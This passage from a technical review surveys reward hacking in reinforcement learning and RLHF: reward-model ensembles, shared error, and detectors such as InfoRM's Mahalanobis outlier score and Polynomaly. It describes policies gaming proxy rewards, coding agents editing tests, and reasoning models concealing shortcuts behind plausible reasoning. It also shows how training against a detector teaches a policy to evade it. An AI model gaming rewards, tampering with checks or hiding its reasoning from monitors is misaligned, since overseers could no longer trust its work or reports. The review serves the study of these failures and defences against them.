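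The decline in the gold score was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when Coste and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which restricted the policy so much that it performed significantly worse.

These results are encouraging, but the gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores. Human raters may have systematic biases, such as a preference for long or confident answers, and every reward model trained on their choices can learn the same bias. The gold model's preferences are correct by definition in this design, so this source of shared error can't arise.

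Later results are also less consistent. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used the variance penalty as a baseline for their own method. Each ensemble had three members, all smaller than the single reward model used for comparison, to keep the total size similar. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a separate evaluator preferred the policy's answer to a human-written one.

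| Task and policy | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three with variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

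The ensemble did worse than one reward model on all four summarization tests and better on both tests of following instructions. On the instruction tests, training against one reward model made the policy worse than it was before training. The ensemble prevented nearly all of that damage but produced no real improvement. Four of the six ensemble results come from a single run. The ensemble may have done badly on summaries because its members were small, but Ono and colleagues report that larger reward models didn't help in the worst case, Pythia 1B.

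### Copies of one language model

Gleave and Irving (2022) had already cast doubt on reward-model ensembles in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They made each member by copying the same pretrained language model, replacing its last layer with a random one, and fine-tuning the whole copy on a different random half of a set of comparisons between summaries. They took the labels from another reward model, whose known probabilities let them calculate the exact error of each prediction.

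In Gleave and Irving's ensemble, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Lu and colleagues had found correlations of 0.61 and 0.79 for world models, even on rollouts that exploited the models' errors. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured error differently, but Gleave and Irving's test should have been easier, since nothing had optimized the summaries against their ensemble. They also used disagreement to choose which 4,096 comparisons people should label, and this worked no better than choosing at random.

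Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pretraining T5, a language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes. At each size, the runs differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of training text. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times per task, producing 25 reward models for every task and size.

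The 25 models performed similarly on ordinary validation data. The largest ones predicted human choices between summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared under optimization. When one reward model picked the best of many answers, models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate that answer, while models with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time.

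Ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining also gave better results. With the largest reward models, summaries selected by the ensemble's mean score beat summaries from the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for the average single model. During reinforcement learning, quality, as scored by a larger reward model, declined most often with single models. With ensembles whose members differed in pretraining, it declined only when the smallest reward models were used for training.

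That evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble, so it may have shared some of the errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those comparisons, to judge which answers were better. Its judgments produced the same ranking of the ensembles but showed more reward hacking.

Among the combining rules Eisenstein and colleagues tested, the mean was usually the best or close to it, and the worst-case rule was generally inferior. Coste and colleagues had found the opposite with noisy labels. The amount of search may partly explain the difference, since Eisenstein and colleagues selected from at most 64 candidates, while Coste and colleagues selected from as many as 12,500. An answer that one ensemble member badly overrates is much more likely to appear in the larger pool, and the mean is the rule most likely to score it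 too highly.

### Hacks that every member rewards

Even the ensembles with different pretraining didn't stop every form of reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues looked by hand for dramatic differences between the trained policies and the comparison data, and described five that the ensemble had failed to prevent.

In the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the comparison data were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. The share was about the same for policies trained against any one of three of the five ensemble members.

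Policies trained to summarize Reddit posts began to write much longer summaries and copy more from the post. With the ensemble, the average summary length doubled, and so did the length of the longest sequence of characters a summary shared with its source. People had preferred slightly longer summaries that copied slightly more, but the policies went far beyond anything those people had been shown.

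A third task rewarded summaries for being consistent with a news article. The summaries got shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. The ensembles helped little on this task, and varying their members' pretraining made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the same simple strategy could score well under every reward model.

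They attribute these failures to where ensembles tend to disagree. Members often differ about close calls between good and bad answers, but an optimizer can move well past those, into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same direction. For example, if every member has learned from short summaries that adding a few words makes a summary slightly better, they may all give a very high score to a summary twice as long.

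### Shared error and member-specific error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection an ensemble gives when its members make some of the same mistakes. They call the members judges, which can be reward models or language models asked to give scores. In the simplest version, judge j's error on an answer is

eⱼ = c + uⱼ

where c is the same for all J judges and uⱼ is specific to one of them. Both parts average zero over the possible answers to a prompt and are independent of each other. The error of the mean score then has variance

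Var(c) + Var(u)/J

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the judges' scores, is

(J − 1)/J · Var(u)

The shared part c moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't appear in the second formula. Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces, not c, which averaging leaves unchanged.

The next step is to ask how much a search can gain from the remaining error. A system draws K answers and returns the one with the highest mean score. The error on that answer can't exceed the largest error among all K. If the errors z₁, …, z_K have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, then for any t > 0

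E[max z] ≤ (1/t) · log Σ E[exp(t·zₖ)] ≤ (log K)/t + t·v/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 log K / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v · log K)

The table shows this for five judges, each with an error variance of 1, and a search over 1,000 candidates. The correlation between two judges' errors is the fraction of the variance they share. The last column gives the number of independent judges whose mean would be equally accurate.

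| Correlation of errors | Variance of the mean's error | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.66 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 2.88 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 3.57 | 1.1 |

For a single judge the bound is 3.72, so five judges with a correlation of 0.9 are barely better than one. Disagreement falls by 90% from the first row to the last, while the bound on overstatement more than doubles. For judges with a given amount of error, less disagreement means more of the error is shared. Low disagreement can also mean the judges are accurate, and a developer who sees only the scores can't tell which is true.

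At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges would lower the bound only from 2.88 to 2.63. More search raises the bound slowly, because the bound grows with the square root of log K. Going from 1,000 candidates to a million multiplies it by 1.41.

This slow growth depends on the assumption about tails. The invented reward model at the start of this report overrated one answer in 10,000 by 3 points and was right about the rest, so its error variance was only 0.0009. With that variance and 10,000 candidates, the formula gives an overstatement of at most 0.13. But the pool has a 63% chance of containing a flawed answer, which the search would select, so the expected overstatement is about 1.9. The bound fails here because an error this rare and this large has much heavier tails than a Gaussian with the same variance, which violates the theorem's assumption. Search is best at finding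 rare, large errors, and Afrin and Shihab warn that estimates based on variance alone can be severely optimistic in such cases.

### Why scores alone can't reveal a shared error

If five judges all give an apologetic answer a score of 8, the scores alone cannot show whether it deserves an 8 or whether it deserves a 5 and every judge overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any function h of the prompt and answer that averages zero to the true quality, and subtracting it from every judge's error, changes the shared error but leaves every score the same. So no calculation on the scores, including the minimum and the variance, can measure shared error without further assumptions or outside evidence.

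Outside evidence can come from people, problems with checkable answers, or a judge outside the ensemble. With an outside judge, a developer estimates each member's error by subtracting the judge's score from the member's score, so any noise in the judge's scores looks like an error that all members share. In a simulation where the error in the ensemble's mean score had a true variance of 0.625, judge noise with variance 1 raised the estimated variance to 1.63. Using two outside judges with independent errors, and taking the covariance between the two sets of estimated errors, brought the estimate back to 0.62.

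Independent outside judges may be hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found that the rank correlation between the models' scores was 0.42 on grade-school math problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

They also audited real reward models, in one case measuring errors against a reward model outside the ensemble and selecting the best of 32 answers. An ensemble of four reward models from three families was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of a little over 0.5. Noise in the outside model would inflate this estimate. Going from one reward model to four did more to correct inflated scores than to improve the choice of answer. Overstatement fell from 1.19 to 0.80 with one language model writing the answers and from 1.27 to 0.69 with another, while the gap in quality between the selected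 answer and the best available one fell from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

The second audit used math problems with known answers, so it didn't rely on an outside judge. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five reward models on 32 answers per problem from a small language model. On average, ensembles of five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single reward models, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

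| Rule | Problems with a correct answer selected |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model | 7.5% |
| Mean of five | 10.0% |
| Lowest of five | 10.8% |
| Mean minus uncertainty penalty | 10.8% |

At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, but every rule failed to pick a correct answer for most of those problems. None of the rules was reliably better than the mean. The test used only 120 problems and a language model that got just 3% of its attempts right, so it may not have detected a modest benefit from the penalty.

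Larger and more varied judges may not be much more independent. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 study by Guneet Kohli in which nine leading language models from seven families, used as judges, amounted to about two independent votes.

### Making the members differ

Varying one part of the training process can expose only errors that depend on that part. A new random seed for the last layer exposes errors that come from that layer's starting weights, and different pretraining can expose errors in the features that layer uses.

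The ensembles that need the least compute also have the least variation among their members. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three output layers on one shared reward model, which takes little more compute than running a single model. This reduced overoptimization in a test with a gold reward model. But all three outputs use the same features, so they share any error that those features cause.

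*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) also uses an ensemble, but gives each member different data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. It rearranges the reweighting formula from the first section so that β · log(π/π₀) serves as the policy's implicit reward for an answer. DPO can over-optimize too. In the paper's experiments, the policy's win rate against the starting model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped.

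Their method, PEPO, splits the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each. It then gives every answer a probability proportional to the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, after an adjustment for each prompt. To sample an answer, the system draws one from a single member and accepts it with a probability equal to the lowest member's probability divided by the drawing member's. Ignoring the adjustment, if the first member draws an answer to which it assigns 20% and the second assigns 2%, the system would accept it one time in ten. When the members favor very different answers, the system rejects many draws, so most of the experiments used a faster approximation that combines the members word by word.

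Barla and colleagues prove that, with enough data, PEPO does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other answers poorly. The proof assumes finitely many prompts and answers and requires an ensemble of at least 3.5 · log(|X| · |A|² / δ) members, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of prompts and answers and δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 1,000 prompts, 1,000 possible answers and δ = 0.05, the ensemble needs 84 members.

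In practice, two or three ensemble members were enough to stop the decline. PEPO's best win rate against the starting model was 76.1% with Llama 3.1 8B and 87.2% with Mistral 7B, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two other conservative methods. With two of the models, adding more members made the results worse because each member had less data to learn from. Splitting the data makes the members' errors more independent but also larger.

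Splitting the dataset doesn't help with a bias that runs through all the labels. If raters favor apologies throughout, every ensemble member learns the same preference. This problem doesn't arise in the theorem, which assumes that people's choices reflect the true reward, apart from random noise. Training members on labels from different sources might expose the bias, but only if the sources don't share it.

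### Pessimism's Paradox

PEPO is pessimistic about answers on which its ensemble members disagree. A simpler conservative approach keeps the policy close to its starting point, in the hope that reward models will be more reliable there. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that this approach can make later reward hacking worse.

They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value keeps the policy closer to the original model. They then used reinforcement learning to train each policy on math problems against the mean score of three reward models, and tracked how many problems it solved. They measured hacking damage by adding up the periods in which reward was ahead of accuracy, with each taken relative to its starting value.

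| β in the first stage | Hacking damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative policy had the most damage and the most disagreement. Yet its answers were slightly closer to the center of the reward models' training data, with a cosine distance of about 0.163 compared with 0.175 for the least conservative policy. A detector based on this distance would have ranked the three policies in the opposite order from one based on disagreement.

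The evidence for the paradox is weak. Sahoo and colleagues tested three settings on one family of models and report no repeated runs. Three unrelated numbers would come out in increasing order one time in six by chance. For most of training, reward was below accuracy on their scale, and the damage measure ignores those periods. In the least conservative run, the difference between reward and accuracy reached −3 million, which suggests they divided by a starting value close to zero.

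Their explanation also has problems. They argue that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to improve except by exploiting the reward models. But the measured variety was almost the same in all three policies, and the proof in their appendix implies that variety should increase with β. The second stage also used a KL penalty whose strength depended on β, so the runs differed in more than their starting policies.

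The experiment at least shows that reward models can disagree without that disagreement providing any protection. All three policies trained on the mean score, so they were not penalized for giving answers on which the reward models disagreed.

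## Whether detectors flag policies that have exploited their reward

Most of the ensemble experiments measured whether ensembles improved training, which doesn't show whether a detector would flag reward hacking once it has begun. To test that directly, researchers collect policies or answers that have already exploited a reward, mix them with normal ones, and check whether a detector can tell them apart.

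### Sudden changes in behavior

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduces Polynomaly, a benchmark for detecting policies that exploit their reward. The researchers built it after seeing how abruptly reward hacking can appear. They trained policies of different sizes on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The rewards were handwritten formulas, not learned models, but the problem is similar because each formula was a reasonable proxy for the goal only under ordinary behavior.

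In one environment, the policy controls self-driving cars that merge onto a highway among simulated human drivers. The goal is short commutes, but one of the proxy rewards is average speed. Small policies made the cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly, while larger policies stopped them on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then went faster, which raised the average speed even though the cars on the ramp stayed stuck.

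In another environment, the policy tightens or loosens social distancing rules during a COVID outbreak, and the proxy reward omits political backlash. Larger policies tightened the rules before there were public signs of infection. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular.

Five of the nine flawed proxy rewards led to a lower true reward, and in four of those cases the true reward dropped suddenly as the policies got larger. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions and conclude that extrapolating trends from smaller models isn't enough to catch them. Checking that the proxy correlates with the true reward wouldn't be enough either, because in most cases the two were still positively correlated in the trained policies.

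### Comparison with a trusted policy

Polynomaly gives the detector a small or medium-sized trusted policy whose true reward is acceptable but not the highest possible. The detector must judge other policies without access to the true reward. One of the researchers labeled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with that of the others. The benchmark leaves out the ambiguous ones.

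The baseline detectors run the unknown policy and compare, at regular steps, the probabilities that it and the trusted policy give to each action. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance, which for a finite set of actions is

½ · Σ (√p − √q)²

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action. The other is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. A policy's score is either the average distance over a run or the range, meaning the largest distance minus the smallest. The table gives the AUROCs.

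| Environment and flaw in the reward | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Highway bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
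| COVID, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task. The detectors that use averages did badly on the hack in which cars stop on the ramp. The samples are also very small. The first task has 21 pairs of a problematic and an acceptable policy, so the difference between 0.810 and 0.762 comes from a single pair. Pan and colleagues also report each detector's best F1 score, which combines recall and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). On the first task all three scored 0.824, the same score a detector would get by flagging all ten policies.

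An invented example shows that the average and the range of daily distances from a trusted policy can rank two policies in opposite orders. On each of 200 days, the trusted policy has an 80% chance of keeping the current COVID rules, a 10% chance of tightening them and a 10% chance of loosening them. Policy A does the same except on four days, when it has an 80% chance of tightening the rules and a 10% chance of keeping them. Policy B has a 70% chance of keeping them and a 20% chance of tightening them every day. The average Hellinger distance is 0.007 for A and 0.010 for B, so B seems more unusual. The range is 0.33 for A and zero for B, so by that measure A does. To choose between the measures, a developer would need to know whether the hack consists of a few drastic decisions or many slightly different ones.

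Small differences across many decisions can also add up to a very different outcome. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, describe a policy for treating a simulated diabetes patient that tends to give slightly less insulin than a safe policy would, because the proxy reward emphasizes the cost of insulin. The two policies' action probabilities are similar, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the policies reach would make this easier to detect than comparing their action probabilities.

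*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports better results for a combination of six detectors, with 82% recall and 78% precision on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes. But two of the detectors compare the proxy reward with the true reward, which a developer worried about a flawed proxy usually can't measure. The figures therefore don't show how well novelty detection works by itself.

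### Reward-hacked answers as outliers

With language models, a detector can examine single answers instead of whole policies. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each answer into 128 or 256 numbers before scoring it. The training objective is to maximize

I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of answers, S is their compressed features, Y is the human choice between them, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The first term favors features that predict people's choices, and the second discourages features that carry any other information about the answers. In practice, the network adds random noise to the features, and the training loss penalizes them for departing from a standard Gaussian. Keeping a detail therefore pays off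 only if it helps to predict the choice.

To detect reward hacking, Miao and colleagues first compute the mean and covariance of these features over answers from the starting model. They then measure the squared Mahalanobis distance d² of each answer from the policy in training. If the starting model's features were Gaussian with k dimensions, d² for an ordinary answer would follow a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. The chance that an ordinary answer lies at least as far out is then

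p = 1 − F(d²)

where F is that distribution's cumulative function. The detector flags answers with p below a threshold such as 0.01. With 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 for ordinary answers, and the detector flags anything above about 168. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's answers that it flags. It should be about 1% before training, and a higher value is meant to indicate more severe reward hacking.

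Real features are only roughly Gaussian. Miao and colleagues discard outlying answers from the starting model to improve the fit, and transform the features to make hacked answers easier to distinguish. Either step could move the false positive rate away from 1%, so a developer would need to measure the actual rate.

They tested the idea on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and on 15 datasets of prompts. In every combination, the hacked answers appeared as outliers in plots, while most normal answers from the trained policy stayed near those of the starting model. With an ordinary reward model, the MOP was low early in training and later rose sharply. *InfoRM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, used a different index, based on the distance between clusters of the policy's answers and the nearest starting-model answers. On one dataset, that index jumped between training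 steps 600 and 700.

The result depends heavily on InfoRM's compressed features. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. Even in InfoRM's features, straight-line distance and cosine distance did not separate hacked answers from normal ones.

### Doubts about the labels and features

GPT-4 labeled answers as hacked or normal. Its instructions listed severe repetition, needless refusals and long digressions from the question as signs of hacking. These make an answer conspicuously strange, so a detector that looks for unusual answers should do well on them. A fluent answer with a false but convincing claim would have counted as normal. The experiments are therefore good evidence that the detector catches conspicuous hacks, but provide little evidence about whether it catches subtle ones.

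The features are also learned from the same human choices as the reward. If raters never checked citations, knowing whether a citation is real would not help predict their choices, and the second term of the objective would push the network to discard that information. The detector and the reward model would then both miss invented citations.

An answer can also be unusual because it is better. In Miao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 preferred the answers of policies trained with InfoRM to the starting model's, yet few of the policies' answers were outliers, which is somewhat reassuring. But these were fairly small models answering chat prompts. A policy that learned to solve problems the starting model couldn't might trigger many more false alarms.

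Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested whether distance from a safe policy can separate improvement from hacking in four small grid worlds. In each world they compared a safe policy, a better one trained on the true reward, and a hacking one trained on the flawed reward. They then scored each policy by

return − λ · distance from the safe policy

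where the return uses the flawed reward and the distance compares how often the policies visit each state and take each action. They asked whether any λ would rank the better policy first.

Suppose the safe policy has a return of 10 at distance 0, a better one has a return of 14 at distance 2, and a hacking one has a return of 30 at distance 5. If each policy's return is reduced by a penalty of λ per unit of distance, the better policy beats the safe one only if λ is below 2 and beats the hacking one only if λ is above 5.3, so no λ ranks the better policy first. An alarm for distances above 3 would flag only the hacking policy, however high its return.

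The grid worlds often had the same problem. Opryshko and colleagues tried two distance measures and two ways of adding randomness to the policies in each of the four worlds, which made 16 combinations. In nine combinations, none of the ten training runs had a suitable λ. Only two combinations had a suitable λ in all ten runs.

Their own method uses novelty to decide which experiences to check. When an agent receives a reward that its current reward model didn't predict, the method simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores both policies with the current value estimates and discards the experience if including it leads to a lower score. In one grid world, this worked about as well as checking every experience. Discarding every surprising experience without a check kept the agent from reaching the best performance, because some surprises were useful. The method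 needs initial data without hacking, and it doesn't help if the reward model already values the hack.

### Watching a score and training against it

A developer can use a detector's score without training the policy on it. Miao and colleagues used the MOP to decide when to stop training. With an ordinary reward model and Llama 2 7B, this gave substantially better answers than training without early stopping, and better answers than using a KL penalty. Using the score to choose when to stop, or which of several runs to keep, slightly favors policies with low scores, but the policy gets no reward for lowering its score.

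Adding the score to the training objective, by contrast, teaches the policy to get high rewards and low detector scores together. Pan and colleagues warned in 2022 that a detector used this way must be adversarially robust, since the policy will optimize against it.

The reweighting formula from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's answers has a flaw the detector can catch, and one in 100,000 has a flaw it can't. The reward model overrates both kinds of answer by 3 points, β is 0.3, and the penalty on detectable flaws is also 3 points.

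| | Visible flaw | Invisible flaw | Share of flawed answers the detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.1% | 0.001% | 99% |
| Optimized without the penalty | 95% | 0.9% | 99% |
| Optimized with the penalty | 0.1% | 18% | 0.5% |

Without the penalty, the detector would give a clear warning while the policy went badly wrong. With the penalty, the policy is much better, since 82% of its answers have no flaw, but the detector misses nearly all the flaws that remain. The detector would still show 99% recall if tested on answers from the starting model or from a policy trained without the penalty.

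InfoRM's penalty is a favorable case. Miao and colleagues penalize the reward by γ times the Mahalanobis distance and train the policy on the result. For Llama 2 7B, the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the penalized policy's answers and how often it preferred the alternative. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Prompts | Against InfoRM without a penalty | Against InfoRM with a KL penalty |
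|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28% to 24% | 57% to 13% |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 39% to 16% | 30% to 24% |
| AlpacaFarm | 29% to 28% | 41% to 19% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41% to 18% | 32% to 27% |

The penalty helped most on the two sets of safety-related prompts, where InfoRM alone had left some reward hacking. The MOP also stayed low, but that is weak evidence because the policy was trained to reduce the distance the MOP is based on. GPT-4's preferences are better evidence because they weren't part of the training objective, although GPT-4 might overlook the same subtle flaws when comparing answers as when labeling them as hacked.

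Miao and colleagues also explain why the penalty should work. Assume the true reward is a weighted sum of the features h(x), and that the data limit the unknown weights to an ellipsoid around their estimate. The lowest reward that any of these weights gives an answer is

estimated reward − √B · √(h(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h(x))

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid and Σ describes how the features vary in the data. Measuring h(x) from its average instead of from zero turns the last term into a Mahalanobis penalty. The penalty is thus a form of pessimism, like those for ensembles, but the argument covers only errors in the weights. If the features omit whether a citation is real, and that matters to the true reward, the assumption fails.

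Retraining the detector along with the policy makes it harder for the policy to exploit a fixed blind spot. Laidlaw and colleagues do this with a discriminator, a network that learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from those of a safe base policy. They alternate between updating the discriminator on fresh behavior and training the policy with a penalty based on the discriminator's output. In the diabetes simulation, the true return was −599,000 without a penalty, −72,600 for the base policy and −47,600 with the best version of this method. Penalizing differences in action probabilities did not improve on the base policy.

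The method still penalizes beneficial changes. In the pandemic simulation, its best result was −10.2, compared with −12.3 for the base policy and −2.7 for a policy trained on the true reward. These results also use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer without access to the true reward couldn't identify that strength directly.

### Coding and reasoning tasks

Coding agents can earn a reward without solving the problem, for example by editing the tests or writing code that recognizes them. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) cited Pan and colleagues and treated the detection of such hacks as anomaly detection. They used a language model to write 517 realistic coding sessions, 268 of which contained a hack, and had software engineers check the sessions. They then had other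 language models look for the hacks.

The best detector in these January 2026 tests, GPT-5.2, had an F1 score of 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it could compare several. Comparison worked best when most sessions were honest. As the share of hacked sessions rose from 10% to 75%, all the models got worse at identifying the kind of hack. This is a serious problem for monitoring during training, because a policy that has converged on a hack will use it in most attempts, and comparing those attempts with one another won't make the hack look unusual. Comparing them with a fixed set of honest sessions might help. The hacks were also written for the test, so it doesn't measure detection of hacks that an optimizer found.

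In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) put real coding agents in an environment that made cheating easy. To detect hacks, they used hidden tests, a check for edited test files and a language model judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. These methods look for cheating directly, so they don't depend on cheating being rare. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known loopholes in text-based games, so a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. This avoids the labeling problem in the InfoRM experiments, but only for the planted loopholes.

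A reasoning model may also use a loophole without mentioning it in its written reasoning. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects this by cutting the reasoning off at different points and measuring how much reward the model can already get. If the problem's ID number gives away the answer, a model that uses it needs very little reasoning to earn the full reward. The method did over 65% better on math problems than a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning, and over 30% better on coding than a 32-billion-parameter one. It measures effort instead of novelty, so it could flag a common hack that looks like ordinary reasoning. But an easy problem also takes little effort to solve honestly, so earning the reward early doesn't prove the model cheated.

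## Failures that search finds on familiar-looking inputs

An input can look in-distribution in one sense but not in another. It can have a high estimated probability under a density model, have features close to those of the training data, or seem normal to a person. For example, a reward hack can look like ordinary reasoning to a person and still produce unusual activations inside a model.

House numbers pass the density test under a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, although anyone can see the difference. Conversely, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) point out in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* that small computed changes people don't notice can give an image zero probability among real ones, for instance by altering background pixels that never vary. Whether two inputs have similar features also depends on which network computes the features,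 as Miao and colleagues found when they compared InfoRM with an ordinary reward model.

With language models, the human test can fail because the text hides the problem. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes "implicit" reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut but writes plausible reasoning that conceals it. Such hacks can arise when a question has few possible answers. For example, a guess on a true-or-false question earns the full reward half the time, regardless of the reasoning.

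### Errors on a sphere

Some errors pass the density test even when the density model is perfect. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, demonstrated this on a simple task. The data are points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A classifier has to determine which sphere a point is on. Measuring the point's distance from the center solves the task perfectly.

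Gilmer and colleagues trained a neural network on 50 million random points and tested it on 20 million new ones, and it made no errors. They then ran a search that started from a correctly classified point and took small steps to increase the network's loss. After each step, they rescaled the point to its original distance from the center, so it stayed on its sphere and the right answer didn't change. The search still found errors. On the inner sphere, they were 0.18 from the starting point on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

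All points on a sphere have the same probability density, so a perfect density model would give the errors the same score as every other point. Neither a low-density alarm nor a two-sided test could distinguish them. A detector that used the network's features might still do so, since points with equal density in the input space can produce unusual activations.

A simpler network shows how a model can be wrong in so many places and still pass a test on 20 million points. It labels a point "inner" if

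α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned. The network is right everywhere only if every α lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, most of the α's were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its squared length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum comes out near the average α, about 0.8, and the individual mistakes cancel. But suppose one α is 1.2. A point on the inner sphere with all its length along that axis gets a sum of 1.2, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere. Random sampling would practically never produce that point, while a search can head straight for it.

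Such a point is itself as ordinary as any other on the sphere, because we can rotate the axes so that any point has all its length along one of them. Only the network's mistakes make one axis special.

### A tiny error rate puts errors close to almost everything

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that errors can't be both fairly common and far away. Suppose a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere. The arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from other points on average is a cap, meaning all points above some height in one direction. Each coordinate of a random point on an n-dimensional sphere is roughly Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n. A cap with a share μ of the points therefore starts at a height of about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard Gaussian's cumulative function. Most points have a height near zero, so their distance from the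 cap is about the same, which gives

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

For 500 dimensions, the formula gives these limits:

| Error rate | Largest possible average distance to an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.21 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.27 |

Making errors 10 million times rarer raises the upper bound on their distance by a factor of only about 2.6. The bound holds for any model, and the networks whose error rates Gilmer and colleagues could measure came close to it.

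The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no errors, and perfect accuracy is sometimes achievable. The simpler network learned a rule with no errors when it had unlimited data, and in fewer than 100 dimensions the search found no errors in the ordinary network either. Real data may also have a more favorable shape than a sphere. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of images but was an average distance of 6.59 from the data, whereas the errors of an ordinary trained network, at a rate of 0.7%, were only 1.3 away. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) gives an example on a 100-dimensional sphere in which confining each class to a smaller region lets a classifier be quite robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* adds that a robust classifier may exist but be hard to find with available algorithms.

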